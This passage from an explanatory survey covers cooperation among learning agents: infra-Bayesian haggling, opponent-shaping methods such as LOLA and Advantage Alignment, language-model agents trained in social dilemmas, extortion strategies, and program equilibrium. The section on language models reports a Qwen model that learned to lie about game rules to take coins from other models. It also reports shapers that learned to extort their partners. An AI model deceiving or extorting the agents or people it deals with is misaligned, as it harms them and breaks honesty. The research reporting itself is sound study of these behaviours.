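The last term vanishes as γ approaches 1, but γ may have to be very close to 1 before the term is small. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to ten states each and payoffs between 0 and 3, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only if the learner looks about nine million rounds ahead. The actual loss may be far smaller, as it was in Alice's search.

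No finite list contains every sharp hypothesis. Gábor shows in a second proposition that the list can grow with the learner's patience without losing the guarantee, so that each hypothesis is included once γ is high enough. This gives a different learner for each γ. A single learner that added hypotheses as it played would sometimes break off a working arrangement to test a more ambitious hypothesis, which might refute its partner's hypotheses. Gábor hopes that the players would settle down again after each interruption, but has not shown it.

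An opponent can't trick a haggler into raising its demands, as it can with the basic aspiration rule, because a haggler's list only gets shorter.

But Proposition 1 doesn't show that two hagglers will do better than their maximin payoffs, since ⊤ may be the only true hypothesis on either list.

### Passwords

To cooperate, two hagglers need many hypotheses under which cooperation begins after a particular series of moves. Gábor calls these password hypotheses. In the stag hunt, Alice might have the hypothesis that if she hunts hare, then stag, then hare, Bob will hunt stag for as long as she does. The hypothesis allows Bob to do anything while she enters the password. If she makes a wrong move, or later stops hunting stag, she has to enter it again from the start. A few opening rounds barely affect a patient player's average payoff, so the hypothesis is worth about 4.

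Bob doesn't know Alice's password and is entering one of his own, not waiting for a signal. Suppose his password is also three moves long and he started at the same time. In the fourth round, each hunts stag because that is the best policy under their own hypothesis, and each sees the other do the same, as predicted. This repeats in every later round, so neither player rejects their hypothesis.

If Bob's password is longer, Alice starts hunting stag while he is still entering it. The first time he hunts hare, he refutes her hypothesis, and she tries another password. A long list of passwords therefore gives the two learners many chances to start cooperating in the same round.

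Gábor conjectures that in any game with only one efficient outcome, and with any number of players, the probability that hagglers reach that outcome approaches 1 as N grows. Each learner's hypotheses have at most N states, where N may differ between learners. The conjecture assumes that password hypotheses keep at least a fixed share α of the prior probability, however large N becomes, and that the lengths of the passwords vary enough.

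Gábor's argument rests on counting. Refuting a hypothesis should usually take more than N rounds, and at least a share α of the hypotheses a learner tries are passwords, so he expects it to try a new password about once every τ = N/α rounds. In a period of τ rounds, there are τᵏ combinations of rounds in which k learners can finish their passwords, and cooperation starts when they all finish in the same round. The number of passwords grows roughly as 2ᴺ, which for large N is far more than τᵏ. The learners should therefore finish together at some point before they run out of passwords.

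For example, if N = 20 and α = 1/2, then τ is 40. Two learners have 1,600 combinations and three have 64,000. There are more than a million passwords of up to 19 moves. If the finishing times were independent and evenly spread, two learners would need about 1,600 rounds on average.

Real finishing times may not be independent or evenly spread, and the conjecture doesn't specify how much the lengths must vary. Having many passwords also weakens the bound behind Proposition 1, because the bound depends on the number of hypotheses. With a million passwords of this size in the stag hunt, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only if the learner looks about 50 billion rounds ahead.

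In the simplest stag hunts, the learners may not need passwords. The hypothesis that Bob always hunts stag is worth exactly 4, while at any γ below 1 a hypothesis with a password is worth slightly less. If step 2 accounts for these differences and both learners have the simpler hypothesis, they hunt stag together from the first round. Passwords matter when the highest-value hypotheses fail, as they must when two hagglers play the prisoner's dilemma.

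### Haggling in the dilemma

Each player in the dilemma would most like to exploit the other. "Bob always cooperates" is a very simple hypothesis worth 3, so Alice starts by defecting. Bob does the same, which immediately refutes both players' hypotheses. They then work through their other hypotheses worth about 3, followed by those worth a little less.

In these hypotheses, the password leads to a repeating cycle of moves. One hypothesis worth 2.9 is that after the password, Bob will always cooperate as long as Alice defects nine times and cooperates once in every ten rounds. Further down the list, the cycles contain more mutual cooperation.

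Alice's demand is the value of the hypothesis she is currently acting on. If that hypothesis is never refuted, she gets at least about that value in the long run, so two demands can last only if some pattern of play satisfies both. The players' average payoffs can't add up to more than 4, so two demands of 2.5 can't both be met. The demands that can last lie in the four-sided region of equilibrium payoffs that Norman draws for this game, where one player can get at most 2.5, which leaves the other with 1.

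The point they reach in the region depends on how fast each player's demand falls, which depends on how many ambitious hypotheses that player has to get through. Gábor expects similar learners to end up cooperating. If one has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, the other will probably exploit it some of the time. As a rough numerical example, suppose both demands fall steadily from 3 and the players settle as soon as some pattern of play satisfies both.

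| Alice's demand falls | Alice gets | Bob gets | Pattern of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| as fast as Bob's | 2 | 2 | both always cooperate |
| twice as fast | 1.5 | 2.25 | Bob defects in a quarter of the rounds |
| four times as fast, or faster | 1 | 2.5 or 1 | Bob defects in half the rounds, or both always defect |

In the last row, Alice's demand falls to 1 while Bob's is still at least 2.5. She could then act on the hypothesis that Bob will cooperate in every second round as long as she always cooperates, which is worth 1 to her and would give him 2.5. But ⊤ is also worth 1 to her. If she tries another hypothesis worth 1 and it fails, she picks again, but once she picks ⊤ she defects for good. Gábor therefore considers mutual defection the more probable result.

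As Bob becomes more stubborn, Alice gives way faster and his payoff rises from 2 to 2.5, but if he is too stubborn, she falls back on ⊤ and his payoff probably drops to 1. A designer who expects the other side to haggle therefore has a reason to add ambitious hypotheses to a learner's list, but adding too many could leave both players with a payoff of 1.

The players may fail to settle even when their demands are compatible, because by then they will have refuted some of the hypotheses they need. Alice's earlier moves may have matched a password by chance, and if Bob's next moves didn't fit the cycle that should have followed, she can no longer use the hypothesis that predicted it. The cycles also have to line up, so if Bob plans to defect in every fourth round, Alice has to expect his defections in those same rounds. Gábor suggests adding looser hypotheses that allow small deviations from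 the cycle as long as these don't reduce the value, but it is unclear whether there would be enough of them.

### Taking turns at the pub

Haggling carries less risk in the pub game. Alice and Bob each start by demanding 3, and their demands become compatible once the total falls to 5. If both demands fall at the same rate, each player gets 2.5 and they alternate between the pubs. If only Alice gives way, her demand stops falling at 2, and she joins Bob at the Bell every evening. Since ⊤ is worth only 1 to these learners, neither should come close to resorting to it, provided each has enough password hypotheses at the right values.

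If the prior favours simple hypotheses, the players are also more likely to reach simple agreements. An alternating cycle needs only two states, while one that gives Alice four evenings in every seven needs seven. Gábor connects this with Schelling points, which are outcomes people naturally aim for when they can't communicate. Suppose three people win a prize only if they all put the letters A, B and C in the same order. There are six orders, but most people would choose ABC.

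Once the learners have stopped changing hypotheses, they repeat the same sequence of moves, which Gábor calls a stable cycle. She conjectures that in a two-player game, this cycle will take one of two forms:

- The players come close to a Pareto-efficient outcome.
- One player uses its maximin strategy, and the other plays a best response to it.

The second case is the outcome that haggling was supposed to avoid. It leaves each player with a payoff of 1 in the dilemma and 3 in the stag hunt. It is harmless only in the pub game, because Bob would join a cautious Alice at the Anchor.

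### Three players

With three or more players, some can settle on an agreement that excludes the others. Gábor expects a group to form a coalition when its members can secure everything they currently demand, whatever the other players do.

In her cake-splitting game, each of three players names one of the others. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, everyone gets 1/3. All three start by demanding 5/12 and keep trying until two of them name each other. The third can't break up that pair and is left with 0, which is also its maximin payoff.

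This outcome is Pareto-efficient, because any change that helped the third player would hurt one of the pair. But trying to match was a bad plan for all three. Before play begins, each has a 2/3 chance of being in the pair, so the plan is worth 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, or about 0.28. Each could have had 1/3 by avoiding a match, for example if Alice named Bob, Bob named Charlie and Charlie named Alice. Hagglers don't reach the 1/3 outcome, because they consider hypotheses worth 5/12 first.

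In the other example, even the final outcome is inefficient. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3.

| Alice and Bob each ask for | Charlie asks for | Payoffs to Alice, Bob and Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2 | anything | 2, 2, 0 |
| any other combination | | 0, 0, 0 |

All three start by demanding 3. If their demands fall at similar rates, Alice and Bob will at some point both ask for 2. They can secure that without Charlie, so they stop there and he gets nothing. If they had held out until Charlie was willing to ask for 1, all three would have been better off.

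When all three demands have fallen to 2, the players could also satisfy them by alternating between the first two rows of the table, which gives each player an average of 2. But all three learners would have to coordinate to do this, while the agreement between Alice and Bob needs only two.

### Haggling equilibrium

The payoff a coalition can secure depends on whether outsiders can coordinate their moves with the coalition's. These learners can't randomize, so to mix heads and tails equally, a coalition would have to follow a fixed cycle, such as alternating between them, and an outsider could time its own moves to that cycle. Gábor therefore counts a payoff as secure only if the coalition would get it even when outsiders coordinate with it in this way. She thinks more sophisticated learners might use cryptography to keep their cycles unpredictable.

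After one coalition has settled on its moves, the remaining players take those moves as given and may form a coalition of their own. This continues until every player belongs to a coalition, which may have only one member. In the final arrangement, no group within a coalition could have secured more for everyone in that group, given the earlier coalitions' moves. Kosoy calls this a haggling equilibrium.

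The two cases of the two-player conjecture correspond to the two ways of dividing two players into coalitions. If the players form a coalition, no other pattern of play gives both of them more. If they don't, one player secures its maximin payoff alone and the other responds to that.

In a review of the essay, Kosoy contrasts this with Nash equilibrium in repeated games, where the folk theorem allows both efficient and inefficient outcomes. She expects a typical haggling equilibrium between two players to be efficient, though not every one is. Two-player games always have at least one efficient haggling equilibrium, but she doesn't know whether games with more players do.

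### How much is established

Kosoy says her review is hardly impartial, since Gábor wrote the essay under her guidance. She still describes the argument that robust learners would reach a haggling equilibrium as pretty informal, and adds that "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present". Conditions such as "varying enough" would need exact definitions before anyone could prove or refute the claims that depend on them.

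When she first announced the idea, Kosoy expected the proof to be fairly straightforward for sharp hypotheses and much harder for hypotheses with probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* leaves both proofs to future work and reports no experiments. Appel and Kosoy's later regret bounds do cover hypotheses with probabilities, but they don't show where two learners adapting to each other will end up. The infra-Bayesian program that Aryal and colleagues built couldn't test the idea either, because it can't represent a hypothesis with more than one state.

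The proposal also depends on the learner using an upper confidence bound algorithm, which chooses the option with the highest value that the evidence still allows. A different learner might meet the guarantee in Proposition 1 without starting from high demands, and the argument for haggling wouldn't apply to it. Gábor regards this as the biggest obstacle to calling the result natural, and she hopes to replace the specific algorithm with a more general condition.

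Kosoy also doesn't think hagglers learn a theory of mind, since they just try one thing after another until something works. Alice never works out what Bob wants or how he makes decisions. That may be good enough when the same two players meet in every round, but players who get a new partner each time have no agreement to settle into. For a population whose members can see their opponents' past experience, Gábor suggests hypotheses about what share of the population is cooperative, but says the problem needs a new idea.

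### Five possible worlds

Kosoy is very unsure what a general theory of interacting agents would look like. She describes five possibilities, modelled on the five worlds that Russell Impagliazzo proposed for complexity theory.

| World | What would be true in it |
|---|---|
| Nihiland | There is no coherent theory of even a single rational agent. |
| Discordia | There is a theory of single agents but none of several agents together, and even very sophisticated agents often fail to coordinate. |
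| Linguistica | Agents fall into types, and only agents of the same type have strong guarantees when they meet. |
| Economica | One theory covers all agents, but it includes requirements that make sense only because there are other agents. |
| Harmonia | One theory covers all agents, and it follows entirely from requirements on a single agent. |

She finds the first two quite unlikely and the other three plausible. She uses reflective oracles, the idealized devices that let Bayesian learners reason about each other, as her example of how Linguistica might come about. Many different oracles are possible, and the learners' guarantees hold only if they all use the same one.

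Haggling could fit into Economica or Harmonia. In Economica, researchers would add a separate requirement that learners reach a haggling equilibrium, then look for efficient algorithms that meet it. In Harmonia, they would find that reasonable requirements on a single learner, such as low regret against every true hypothesis, already lead to that equilibrium. This argument is closer to Economica because it relies on high opening demands and a large supply of passwords, neither of which Proposition 1 requires.

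Haggling could also belong in Linguistica. Kosoy would place a theory there if even slightly different agents had much weaker guarantees with each other, and in Economica if the guarantees weakened gradually as the agents became less alike. In the dilemma, the expected outcome at first changes gradually, and the faster Alice's demand falls, the more often Bob exploits her. But once her demand falls so fast that it reaches 1 well before his comes down, the likely result is mutual defection.

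## Learners that shape each other's learning

A haggler never accounts for how its own moves affect what the other player learns. Opponent shaping, a family of machine learning methods, uses that effect. A shaper assumes that the other player is learning to raise its own payoff, rather than being fixed or hostile. It acts so that the other player learns something useful to the shaper.

### From the ordinary update to LOLA

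Suppose Alice's behaviour depends on an adjustable number θ₁ and Bob's on θ₂. In practice each would be a long list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be Alice's expected payoff in the repeated game and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) Bob's. In ordinary gradient learning, each player takes small steps in the direction that raises its own payoff:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∂V₁/∂θ₁

θ₂ ← θ₂ + α ∂V₂/∂θ₂

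Here α is the step size. Each player treats the other's number as fixed, although both numbers keep changing. In the repeated dilemma, these learners usually end up defecting, for much the same reason that learners with no external regret do.

In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A LOLA learner tries to raise the payoff it will get after the other player's next learning step, which adds a term to its update:

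θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The number η is the size of the step Alice expects Bob to take. The first factor after it is how much Alice gains when Bob's number rises. The second is how much changing her own number alters the direction in which Bob learns. Their product measures what Alice gains by influencing Bob's learning.

### Why the extra term favours tit-for-tat

In the repeated dilemma, suppose Alice cooperates with probability p after Bob has cooperated and with probability q after he has defected. Bob cooperates with the same probability y in every round. If both are very patient, only the long-run averages matter, and Alice cooperates in a share x = q + (p − q)y of the rounds. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so

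V₁ = 1 − x + 2y and V₂ = 1 − y + 2x.

With the ordinary update, Alice treats y as fixed. Any cooperation then lowers her payoff, so she reduces both p and q until she always defects.

But Bob's learning depends on p and q. His payoff changes with y at a rate of 2(p − q) − 1, so he learns to cooperate if p exceeds q by more than 1/2. Alice can push him toward cooperation by raising p or lowering q, and she gains if he cooperates more. LOLA's extra term is therefore 2η(2 − p + q) for p and the negative of that for q.

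If p, q and y all start at 1/2 and η is 0.25, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both p and q. The extra term adds 1 for p and subtracts 1 for q. Alice's first step therefore raises p and lowers q, towards the values 1 and 0 that define tit-for-tat. If η were below 1/8, the extra term for p would be smaller than the ordinary gradient, so p would fall too, though more slowly than q.

### LOLA's record

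Two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary gradient learners defect. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, count this among the method's notable successes but list its limitations. LOLA requires access to the other player's learning rule, it considers only the immediate effect on the other's learning, and its second derivatives are hard to estimate from experience. Several later variants improved LOLA's stability or consistency, but Garcia Segura and colleagues think these core problems remain.

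Alice also needs Bob's parameters to calculate the extra term exactly. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) object to this requirement in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. They also object to the method's asymmetry, since each LOLA learner models the other as an ordinary gradient learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA.

Lu and colleagues' alternative treats a whole series of games as one larger game. Each of the shaper's moves in the larger game is a choice of strategy for the next ordinary game, and the other player learns between games. The shaper can then discover by trial and error which strategies lead to high payoffs later, without using derivatives of the other player's learning rule.

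### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a multiplication. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the player's average expectation in that situation. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage was positive. Advantage Alignment replaces Alice's advantage in round t with

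A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where the sum runs over the rounds k before t and β sets the strength of the extra term. The term multiplies Alice's past advantages by Bob's current one, and its sign depends on both.

| Alice's recent rounds | Her current action | Effect of the extra term on that action |
|---|---|---|
| better than expected | good for Bob | more likely |
| better than expected | bad for Bob | less likely |
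| worse than expected | good for Bob | less likely |
| worse than expected | bad for Bob | more likely |

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for Alice and +2 for Bob, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If Alice's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 1.62. The total is 0.62, so Alice becomes more likely to cooperate. If her earlier advantage was −2 instead, the total is −2.62 and she becomes less likely to cooperate.

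The derivation assumes that Bob is learning to maximize his own payoff and chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often. When recent rounds have gone well for Alice, Bob's moves probably helped. If she now does something good for him, she makes those moves more valuable to him, so he has reason to repeat them. Actions that are good for both players therefore reinforce each other, and a player who has just been exploited learns to retaliate.

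Duque and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the strategies are parameterized, LOLA's update contains a similar product of advantages. They also prove that their extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, which they present as a sign of stability. But permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so if two learners had already reached it exactly, the extra term would not push them towards cooperation.

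In simulations, the learners started with other strategies and came to play something close to tit-for-tat. In a version of the coin-collecting game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect couldn't exploit them. The hardest test was a game in which seven agents pick apples that don't grow back if no other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that overharvested. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit others scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63 and the next best method 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, which the benchmark's contest rules allow, so a typical run may do worse.

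### Language models that learn to be greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* whether language models need this kind of help. Unlike the small networks in earlier experiments, these models have already learned human norms of cooperation from their training. The researchers had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with roughly four to eight billion parameters play three games of ten rounds each.

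The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The prompt labeled the actions A and B and didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma, so that a model couldn't just recall what it had read about the game.

In the second game, called Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each player values each kind of item at 1 or 10 apiece, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each they want. If their combined requests for an item exceed ten, each gets a share in proportion to their request.

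For example, suppose each book is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, each hat is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and each ball is worth 1 to both. If Alice takes the books, Bob takes the hats, and they share the balls, both get 105. If both ask for everything, both get 60. If only Alice asks for everything, she gets about 112 and Bob about 53. The split is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide coins, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values the coins more. Each player sends one message before stating how many coins they want, and both hands become public before the next round. The players have to tell each other the truth about their hands to give the coins to whoever values them more.

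For ordinary training, the researchers ran groups of complete games with the same random draws and made moves more likely if they led to payoffs above the group's average. Each model played against itself and learned only from its own payoff. The researchers trained only a small set of weights added to the model.

All the models began the dilemma with payoffs above the level of mutual defection, then fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, models learned to ask for everything, including items they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

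### What Advantage Alignment changed

Piche and colleagues then repeated the training with the Advantage Alignment term. On average, a model played half of the games against an earlier version of itself, to keep it from adapting only to its own latest behavior. Training against earlier versions without the term failed to produce cooperation.

| Game | With itself or a cooperator | With a greedy player |
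|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | cooperates | cooperates in the first round, then defects |
| Split No-Comm | with itself, about 86% of the full cooperative payoff | earns slightly less than a greedy player would |
| Trust-and-Split | cooperates, with high payoffs | almost always defects |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models played tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, a player using exact tit-for-tat would average 3 points per round with a cooperator and 0.9 with a permanent defector, who would average 1.4. In Split No-Comm, a single greedy request could lead to lasting retaliation.

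Another simple remedy is to train models on the sum of both players' payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way cooperated perfectly, but greedy players took everything from them. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated almost as well and were harder to exploit.

The researchers also trained a Qwen model against two fixed models from OpenAI, GPT-5 nano, a small closed model, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open one, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model learned to exploit both in Trust-and-Split. Its rewards began to overtake GPT-5 nano's after about 150 training steps. The Qwen model sometimes misstated which hand beats which, then claimed the coins, and the other model accepted. In one such exchange, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. The GPT-5 nano experiment was a single run against a small model, so it is little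 evidence about stronger ones.

When a new learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment model instead, it learned to cooperate because acting greedily no longer increased its payoff. However, the researchers ran this test with the six models that had achieved the highest joint payoffs. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split had ended in permanent defection, as had two of eight in Split No-Comm, and one run in the dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues attribute the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which made the models drift from the required format.

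The strength of the extra term, β, also needed tuning. If β was too small, training produced greedy models again. If it was too large, a model could increase the product of advantages by making its own advantages negative.

Training also required information that rival developers might not share. The update for one player uses the other's advantages, which depend on the other's payoffs. After training, the model needs only what it can observe in the game.

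### Two meanings of robust

Piche and colleagues call a model robust if others can't exploit it. Such a model stops cooperating when it sees evidence that the other player is uncooperative. A learner that picks the action with the best worst-case outcome would instead defect from the first round.

Exact tit-for-tat comes close to meeting both standards in this dilemma. It earns 0 when it cooperates with a defector, but it then defects until the other player cooperates again, and it earns 5 in that round. Its total over the whole game can therefore fall at most 1 point below what constant defection guarantees.

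A model that has learned something like tit-for-tat doesn't have this guarantee. The researchers tested their models against cooperators, greedy players and new learners, but an untested opponent might still exploit a weakness. Trust-and-Split especially has far too many possible messages to check them all. The training update also rewarded the models' average payoffs against the partners they happened to meet, rather than their worst-case payoffs.

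### Extortion

Alice can get Bob to cooperate without offering him a fair deal. In the example with p and q, he learns to cooperate as long as p exceeds q by more than 1/2. Suppose she sets p to 0.6 and q to 0. If he always cooperates, she gets 2.4 and he gets 1.2. If he always defects, both get 1. Bob will therefore learn to cooperate, although Alice keeps most of the benefit. Her long-run gain over mutual defection is seven times his, however he plays.

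William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies of this kind in 2012. Lu and colleagues say that, as far as they knew, their shaper was the first learning method to discover one in the repeated dilemma. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports similar behaviour from several shaping methods, including in the coin game. Some shapers in that paper learned a cruder tactic, collecting coins so efficiently that the other player never learned to play.

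Language models can also shape each other's learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired two copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One updated its weights after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its play affected its partner's learning. Two ordinary learners defected in the prisoner's dilemma and got 1 each, but the shaper steered its partner into an outcome it could exploit. It did the same in chicken and matching pennies.

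The same shaping method also helped both players in the stag hunt and in a more cooperative version of the dilemma, where the shaper guided its partner towards outcomes with higher joint payoffs. A shaper that maximizes its own payoff gains nothing by exploiting its partner when the best outcome for the pair also gives the shaper its highest payoff.

### When both players try to extort

Two players who both use Alice's extortion strategy end up defecting, because each cooperates only 60% as often as the other. But each has a reason to cooperate more. An extra cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1 but leads the other player to make 0.6 more cooperative moves on average, which raises the first player's payoff by 1.2. If both keep learning, their attempts at extortion may therefore lead them to cooperate.

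In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained learning-aware agents against ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Learning-aware agents see several games in a row, so they can observe how a partner learns. Even agents that started out always defecting learned to extort the ordinary learners. When two of these extortionists then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

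Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed learning-aware agents with ordinary learners from the start. Playing with ordinary learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to stop defecting and try extortion, and playing with each other gave them a reason to offer better terms. A group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other, because they had no simpler partner whose learning they could observe.

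The same explanation accounts for why LOLA learners became less cooperative when they looked further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues found that the learners cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but their payoffs fell when they looked many steps ahead. The policies they learned with the long look-ahead still extorted a new ordinary learner, so both players were trying to exploit each other. Over a few steps, the partner that each learner imagines stays close to the real one, which is itself a shaper that resists extortion. Over many steps, the imagined partner becomes easy to extort.

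For larger problems, Meulemans and colleagues derived an update that doesn't require the other player's parameters or second derivatives. It accounts for ordinary learners usually updating on a batch of games at once. A single move barely changes the ordinary learner's update, but that update then affects every later game in the batch. Earlier shaping methods gave too much weight to the current game and failed to capture this effect. In the mixed group, agents trained with Lu and colleagues' update all defected, while agents trained with the new update cooperated with each other and extorted the ordinary learners.

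They also tried a game in which players pick apples, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. The learning-aware agents made ordinary learners do more of the cleaning. Yet the ordinary learners earned more on average than they did with partners trained by other methods, because there were more apples. A learner can therefore be exploited by a shaper and still earn more than it would without one, as Bob does when he gets 1.2 instead of 1.

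### Inferring the partner during the game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without a special shaping update. Their agents are sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that has happened so far. Such a model can adapt to a partner within a single game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

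Each agent played 100-round dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a simple player. The simple player's probability of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round was chosen at random and then fixed. The agent had to work out from its partner's moves which kind of partner it had. Agents trained with either of two methods, one a standard form of reinforcement learning, came to cooperate with each other.

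Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. An agent trained only against the simple players learned to identify each one's strategy and find a good response within the game. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned extortion by exploiting the first agent's adaptation, just as Alice exploits Bob's. Two extortionists trained against each other then moved towards cooperation.

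Each agent thus plays both roles that Meulemans and colleagues had assigned to separate agents. It adapts quickly within a game, so a partner can extort it, and its weights change slowly between games, so it can learn to extort a partner. The agents defected if they trained only with each other or if they knew from the start whom they were facing. In both cases they had no need to infer the partner's strategy, so there was no learning within the game for a partner to shape.

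This may help explain why Piche and colleagues' models became greedy when they trained only against themselves. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data, could learn to cooperate in the same way. Their evidence comes only from small networks in the repeated dilemma, so the suggestion remains a conjecture for larger models and more complex games.

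### Shaping a cautious learner

All these shapers trained with partners that try to raise their average payoff. A robust learner would respond differently, and planning for the worst case protects it only in some games. Matching pennies is one of them. One shaper in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* won 0.9 per round in that game from an ordinary learner, which could have held any opponent to an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin.

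In the dilemma, extortion leaves the victim with more than its maximin payoff, so guaranteeing that payoff doesn't rule out extortion. Suppose Bob is an infra-Bayesian learner whose best true hypothesis is that Alice cooperates with probability at least 0.6 after he cooperates. He would cooperate, since this guarantees him about 1.2, and she would get 2.4.

If Bob acts on the vacuous hypothesis, he defects whatever Alice does, so she can neither extort him nor lead him to cooperate.

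## Agents that can read or bind each other

A cautious player defects in the dilemma because the other player might defect. Haggling and opponent shaping are ways to work around that risk over many rounds without removing it. Two other remedies change the game and can work in a single round. If Alice's program can read Bob's before it acts, she can make her cooperation depend on his. If the players can sign an enforceable contract, neither has to fear cooperating and being left with 0.

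Agents that can read or bind each other are part of the research agenda that Conitzer and Oesterheld set out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. AI agents differ from the players that game theory usually studies because people can copy them, inspect their code and run them in simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld want researchers to work out how such differences could help agents cooperate.

### Cooperating only with a copy

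In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the player's action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player could gain by submitting a different program. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues trace the simplest cooperative program back to the 1980s and call it CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

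Suppose Alice submits CliqueBot. If Bob submits an exact copy, both get 2. If he submits anything else, her program defects and he gets at most 1. He can't do better than submit a copy, and neither can she, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

CliqueBot is also safe for a cautious player. It earns 2 against a copy of itself and either 1 or 3 against any other program, so Alice can use it to cooperate without risking 0. Bob can still submit a program that always defects, so the most Alice can guarantee herself is still 1. A program that always defects also guarantees her 1, so the maximin rule doesn't favour either program. Alice needs some further reason to choose CliqueBot, such as the chance that Bob has chosen it too.

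That chance may be small if the players haven't agreed on the code. In the 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space in one program would be enough to make both defect. Both would also defect if one program used the rule "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" and the other used the equivalent rule "if the programs are the same, cooperate, else defect".

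Comparing code can also sustain unfair bargains. If Alice's program always cooperates with its agreed partner and Bob's does so only 60% of the time, she gets 1.2 and he gets 2.4, as in the extortion example. She accepts this because any other program would leave her with at most 1. In general, programs like these can sustain any feasible payoffs above the players' minimax payoffs, as in the folk theorem for repeated games. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about this result because it allows many bad outcomes, and two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

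### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it is as safe as CliqueBot.

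The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to depend on what the other can prove, and so on without end. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, resolves this. It states that if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

Let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that Bob's does. The argument for cooperation then has five steps:

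1. If A is provable, Bob's program will find a proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. The proof system can establish this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

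The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. FairBots that only search for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. If a program defects when it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates, two copies of it both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof with the two words swapped. The swap leaves the same pair of programs but reverses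 both actions, so the two programs must act differently from each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and the other program cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues proved this for one specific proof system and checked their results by computer. The outcomes of some other pairings are still unknown. For example, FairBot may face a program that cooperates only because its own search for a proof failed. FairBot would cooperate in return only if it could prove that failure within its own length limit, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If none exists, FairBot defects, which is safe but misses a chance to cooperate.

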